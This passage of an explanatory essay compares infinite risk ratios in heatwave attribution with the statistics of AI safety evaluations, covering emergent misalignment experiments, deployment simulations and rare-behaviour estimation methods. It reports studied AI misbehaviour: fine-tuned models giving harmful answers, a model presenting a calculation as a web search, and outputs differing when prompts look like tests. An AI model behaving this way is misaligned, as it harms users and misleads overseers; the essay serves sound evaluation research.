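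The phrase "could not have happened" literally means that p0 is exactly zero, and neither a count of zero nor a fitted endpoint can prove that. For the Siberian heat of early 2020, World Weather Attribution used the weaker wording "almost impossible" and gave a lower bound of 600 on the risk ratio.

The June 2026 heatwave in western Europe shows how wording changes between a study and the news. It came 50 years after a famous British heatwave, and scientists and the media often compared the two (Otchere, 2026, *How climate change intensified Europe's record-breaking June heat*). According to Axios' *Europe swelters under record June heat* (2026), the researchers used weather observations and forecasts to compare today's climate with those of 1976 and 2003. Otto and colleagues' standard for a full attribution also requires climate models.

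*Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (World Weather Attribution, 2026) reports in its main findings that, in the climate of 1976, such temperatures would have been virtually impossible in June and "highly unlikely at any time of the year". In 2003, the daytime heat would have been only about 10 times less likely than today. The main findings do not include the factor of 200 that St. John reports for the heat as a whole, although the summary also gives a range of "tens to hundreds of times".

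The qualifications soon disappeared. The last main finding already omits the month, calling such events "virtually impossible just 50 years ago". The Straits Times replaced the date with "without human-caused climate change". The headlines on St. John's report and Weise's *‘This is climate change’* (2026) also shortened "virtually impossible" to "impossible".

Replacing the date matters least, because a climate without any human-caused warming would have been cooler than that of 1976, making the heat even less likely. Leaving out June matters more, because the study found a lower probability for such heat in June than for the year as a whole. Dropping "virtually" turns a very small probability into zero.

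## AI behaviours never observed in a baseline model

Researchers who test AI language models run into the same zero in the denominator. They change a model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small, specialised dataset), then count how many answers from the changed model and from the original, or baseline, model show an unwanted behaviour. Here p1 and p0 are probabilities per answer instead of per year. If 200 of 1,000 answers from the changed model show the behaviour and none of 1,000 from the baseline do, the estimated risk ratio is infinite.

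The lower bound on the risk ratio that Hansen and colleagues derived for counts also applies to AI behaviours, as long as the hits (trials in which the behaviour appears) are independent. When both models have the same number of trials, 200 hits against none in the baseline give a lower bound of about 66, and five against none are still the fewest that exclude "no change" at 95% confidence.

| Changed model | Baseline model | Lower bound on the risk ratio |
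|---|---|---|
| 4 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 5 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 66 |
| 4 of 1,000 | 0 of 10,000 | 9.0 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 0 of 10,000 | 660 |

The lower bound on the ratio rises in proportion to the number of baseline trials, as long as none of them shows the behaviour. More such trials never give the ratio an upper bound, because the Clopper–Pearson interval for p0 (the standard exact interval for a proportion) starts at zero when the behaviour is never observed, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

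Observing no cases of a behaviour is also less informative about its rate when the behaviour is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. That result is about 14 times more likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, a test would need about 460,000 independent prompts for a result of no harmful answers to be ten times more likely at a rate of 1 in 200,000 than at 1 in 100,000.

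### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and got harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, then gave it 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. A second language model scored every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. Of the 1,344 answers, 360 (26.8%) were misaligned. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on harmless medical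 advice and found no misaligned answers among 112.

The estimated ratio is infinite, because the medical model had 360 hits and the control had none. The lower bound is about 10. It would be about 120 with equal numbers of trials, but the control had only a twelfth as many. Even a bound of 10 overstates the evidence, because the control answered different prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir say the two rates are not a matched comparison. Their other results show that the rate depends on the prompts. The medical model's rate was 26.8% on the 168 prompts and 38.9% on a separate set of nine. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the rates were 34.5% and 50.7%.

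The judge and its thresholds define the event, much as a temperature threshold defines a heatwave. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules. The share of answers judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

A different judge can also turn an infinite ratio into a finite one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, changed the prompt instead of the model. They put eight harmful answers into the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, either as examples of how the assistant responds or as documents to consult, and then asked about other subjects. To check the judge, people rated a sample of the answers without knowing which kind of prompt had produced them. For harmful advice about extreme sports, the results were:

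| Rater | Misaligned with examples | Misaligned with documents | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 26.3% | 0.0% | infinite |
| Human raters | 26.3% | 1.3% | about 20 |

The sample had 320 answers in four groups. If the groups were equal in size, a single answer that the judge missed accounts for the difference between a risk ratio of infinity and one of 20. Over the whole sample, the judge missed about 15% of the answers that people considered misaligned.

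Liu and colleagues avoid infinite ratios by reporting the difference between the two rates, which was 31.6 percentage points for sports in the full experiment. Like the change in a heatwave's intensity, this difference stays finite. The difference is less useful for rare behaviours, because a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 is a hundredfold increase but only about 0.01 percentage points.

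The risk ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on harmless but odd material and found misalignment in 5.88% of its coherent answers after one dataset and 4.52% after another. Against a baseline of about 5%, a rate of 26.8% would give a ratio of about 5. Comparing a model fine-tuned on harmful content with the original model measures the effect of all the fine-tuning, so a harmlessly fine-tuned baseline comes closer to isolating the effect of the harmful content.

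Domingues and colleagues make both comparisons. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment over the original models. This is consistent with the 5% that Gupta and colleagues found, because training on good answers to ordinary prompts is a much milder change than training on a dataset of strange preferences.

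### Why repeated answers are not independent trials

It is easy to ask a model the same question 100 times, but the answers all share whatever in the question provokes or prevents the behaviour. Suppose that 10% of the prompts people use would lead the baseline to show the behaviour half the time, and the other 90% never would, so the true p0 is 5%. A researcher picks ten prompts at random and collects 100 answers to each. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten is a provoking prompt, in which case none of the 1,000 answers will show the behaviour. If the researcher treated those answers as independent trials, they would conclude that p0 is below 0.3%, when it is about 17 times that.

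The changed model's 200 hits in 1,000 answers could also all come from two of the ten prompts, if it showed the behaviour in every answer to those two. As evidence about prompts in general, that would be closer to two hits against none than to 200 against none. The lower bound on the risk ratio for two hits against none is 0.29.

The bound of 66 still holds for the average rate over those ten prompts, because each answer the model samples at random from a fixed prompt is a new draw. More answers per prompt improve the estimate for that prompt, but only more prompts can improve the estimate for prompts in general. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem when one heatwave set the yearly record at dozens of neighbouring weather stations.

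According to Gupta and colleagues, much of the research on emergent misalignment uses about 50 questions, and some uses fewer than ten. If Haseeb and Tahir's control answered each prompt eight times, as in their main test, its 112 answers came from only 14 prompts. Seeing no misalignment on 14 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 19% of prompts provoking it. Domingues and colleagues built a test with 3,202 items partly to avoid such small sets.

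Liu and colleagues averaged the repeated answers to each question, so that asking a question more often did not give it more weight. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions and whole sets of the harmful examples in the prompt. They also removed questions close to the subjects of the harmful advice, which left 35 of 64, and grouped those into 16 families of similar questions. With each family counted once, the examples still produced about 27 percentage points more misalignment than the documents.

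Resampling fails for conditions without any hits, so Liu and colleagues use Wilson intervals for those conditions. These intervals treat each answer as a separate trial, so they are probably too narrow when applied to prompts in general.

### More trials from real conversations

The obvious remedy is to run the baseline on many more prompts, preferably ones that people really send. OpenAI does something like this before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and later compared them with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and their forecasts were generally within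 a factor of two to five of the real rates.

Rare behaviours are harder to predict. After GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies, about 18-fold. The simulation had correctly predicted a rise, but only from 0.7 to 1.3, a ratio of about 2. OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before, found no such content in either model, so its ratio was undefined (0/0).

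To keep ratios finite when a count is zero, Williams and colleagues estimate each rate as

(hits + 1/2) / (replies + 1)

Estimating each model's rate by its average under the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a hit to each count, keeps the ratio finite. But as with climate runs, the ratio then mostly reflects how many replies the researchers examined. If one model has 20 hits in 100,000 replies and the other has none in 100,000, the ratio is 41. If the second model has none in 1,000,000, the ratio is 410.

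The team committed in advance to a detection threshold of about 1 in 35,000 replies for unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in roughly 700,000 replies. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

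### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by using probabilities instead of hits. A query that produces only harmless answers in a test may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000 of producing a harmful one. They call this the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

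ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, since it goes to infinity as p approaches 1. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Calculate the score of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line by least squares: log(share) = aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. Convert the score at that point back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

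The straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, a GEV distribution with a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues assume that the shape parameter is zero instead of estimating it from the data.

Suppose the line gives p = 1 in a million for the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is 2/3 of its earlier value. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 2/3 again, giving 6.1 and then 4.1. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have a p of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

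Jones and colleagues tested this on four of Anthropic's models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They wrote up to 100,000 requests per substance with the help of another model. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 requests to between 10,000 and 90,000 for the riskiest query, and up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. For comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p is log-normal. The average errors, on a logarithmic scale and converted to factors, were:

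| What the method forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the later queries | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

The log-normal fit again shows how poorly ordinary values can predict a tail. Its forecasts of the highest p were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel forecasts, which erred more often on the side of caution. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of 50, so some missed by far more.

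In a more realistic but smaller test, the researchers estimated p by sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key term. Predictions of the highest p were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, probably in part because these probabilities were higher. The method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

The forecasts have no confidence intervals, and the line depends on just ten scores. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If such a forecast were used as p0 in a risk ratio, its whole error would carry over into the ratio.

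### Estimating the risk of a single query

The fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harmful answers, because a model can give the same information in many different words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a given query.

Testing one answer per query can miss harmful behaviour. Researchers gave five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

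Collecting 10,000 answers for every query is expensive, so they use importance sampling, the method that made hot summers common in climate simulations. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They can also blend it with the original model, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They then collect k answers from the altered version and calculate

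p ≈ (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

The method needs access to the model's parameters, a query and a judge. It gives an estimate of p for that query.

Estimates from 1,000 altered samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison left out every query with a baseline count of zero, meaning that none of its 10,000 ordinary samples contained a harmful answer. For one query, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10^-12, and checking that by ordinary sampling would take about 200 billion answers to see a single harmful one.

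Small changes in a request's wording can change the estimated probability more than any of these errors. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One rephrasing raised the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. For another request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero even with importance sampling, and one rephrasing raised it to 14%.

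### Searching among prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that looks for rare behaviour across prompts instead of across answers. It needs no access to the model's parameters, so it also works for commercial models. The user supplies a measure of how severe a response is, a threshold, and a second model, usually small, that defines the prompts. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a string of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the second model's vocabulary. This gives a well-defined distribution of prompts, but the prompts do not resemble what people write.

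The search works much like the cloning algorithm of Ragone and colleagues:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each response.
2. Keep the most severe 10%. Make small random changes to the numbers behind these prompts to produce new ones, and accept only those that are still in that severe group, until there are 1,000 again.
3. Repeat until many of the responses pass the threshold. Each repetition multiplies the probability by 0.1.

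Estimating how often Qwen3-14B gives very repetitive responses took three rounds, after which 41% of the responses passed the threshold. Each round contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. The estimate used 3,700 responses.

Eshra and colleagues covered only two behaviours, excessively long responses and repetitive ones. They compared four of their estimates with direct sampling, and in each case the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from sampling. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in that comparison and did not check rarer events.

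### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

An AI baseline has an advantage over a counterfactual climate because researchers can keep the baseline model and run it as often as their budget allows. Nobody can rerun the Earth without human-caused warming, so researchers can only approximate that world with a climate model. With infinitely many answers from the AI baseline, the estimate of p0 would be correct for that model, apart from the judge's mistakes.

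The advantage is smaller for commercial models because a company can change the model without changing its name, so Liu and colleagues record the date of every run. Test conditions can also differ from those in real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would present a calculation as a web search at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Measuring a heatwave does not change the weather, but a model's output may change when a prompt looks like a test. An automated detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

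A second difference concerns whether p0 can be zero. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token i in its vocabulary a number z_i and, in ordinary sampling, chooses it with probability

exp(z_i/T) / the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j

where the temperature T controls how varied the output is. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability and so does every text. If any possible text would count as the behaviour, p0 is above zero and the true ratio is finite. Haseeb and Tahir sampled in this way, so the control's true rate of misalignment cannot be zero, even though they counted none in 112 answers.

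Many systems cut off unlikely tokens, for example by choosing only among the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability. Others always take the single most likely token. Some texts are then impossible for a given prompt, so a risk ratio can be truly infinite. The infinite ratio would come from a known setting, whereas in climate attribution it usually comes from the upper limit of a fitted distribution, which may be wrong. Changing the setting would make the ratio finite again without changing the model.

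The tail itself is also harder to extrapolate. Fits to heat extremes have some support from physics, because warming moves the whole distribution in roughly the same direction and rising air limits how hot the surface can get. Nothing comparable says how fine-tuning should change the distribution of a model's answers. RareTrap's results for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 show how strange such a tail can be:

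| Response length (tokens) | Share of prompts with longer responses |
|---|---|
| 637 | 10% |
| 1,267 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 0.93% |

Nearly every response that passed 1,267 tokens went on to 20,000, presumably because the model was stuck in a loop. Extrapolating an exponential tail from the first two rows would have put the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens at around 10^-32. The responses clearly come from two populations, but the researchers could see this only because they could generate more of the rare ones. Researchers could not settle whether the 2021 heatwave came from a separate population.

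The last difference is the most important for the risk ratio. Weather comes from one climate, whereas the prompts for an AI model come from whatever distribution the researcher chooses. As Kaur puts it, a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the prompts, the scoring rule and the way of sampling. RareTrap's estimates for two recent models show that the ratio changes along with the rates:

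| Behaviour | Model that supplied the prompts | Qwen3.8-27B | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive length | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.2% | 0.13% | 55 |
| Excessive length | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.6% | 0.67% | 13 |
| Repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.87 |
| Repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.09% | 0.61% | 0.14 |

Neither set of prompts is the right one, and the researchers warn against treating any of these figures as rates in real use. Real conversations are better for estimating those rates, but users' habits change, and someone who wants a harmful answer will keep rewording the request.

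The lower bound holds despite all of these differences if the claim is narrow enough. Suppose the 200 hits and the 1,000 clean baseline answers came from 1,000 different prompts, drawn at random from real conversations and given once to each model. A researcher could then say that the change made the behaviour at least 66 times more common in conversations of that kind, under that judge and those sampling settings. If there were only ten prompts, the claim would cover only those ten. Either way, the researcher could not tell from the count how rare the behaviour is in the baseline. Importance sampling and RareTrap can estimate that, but direct sampling has confirmed their results only down to probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000 at best. A ratio in the millions therefore depends on an estimate of p0 that nobody has checked.
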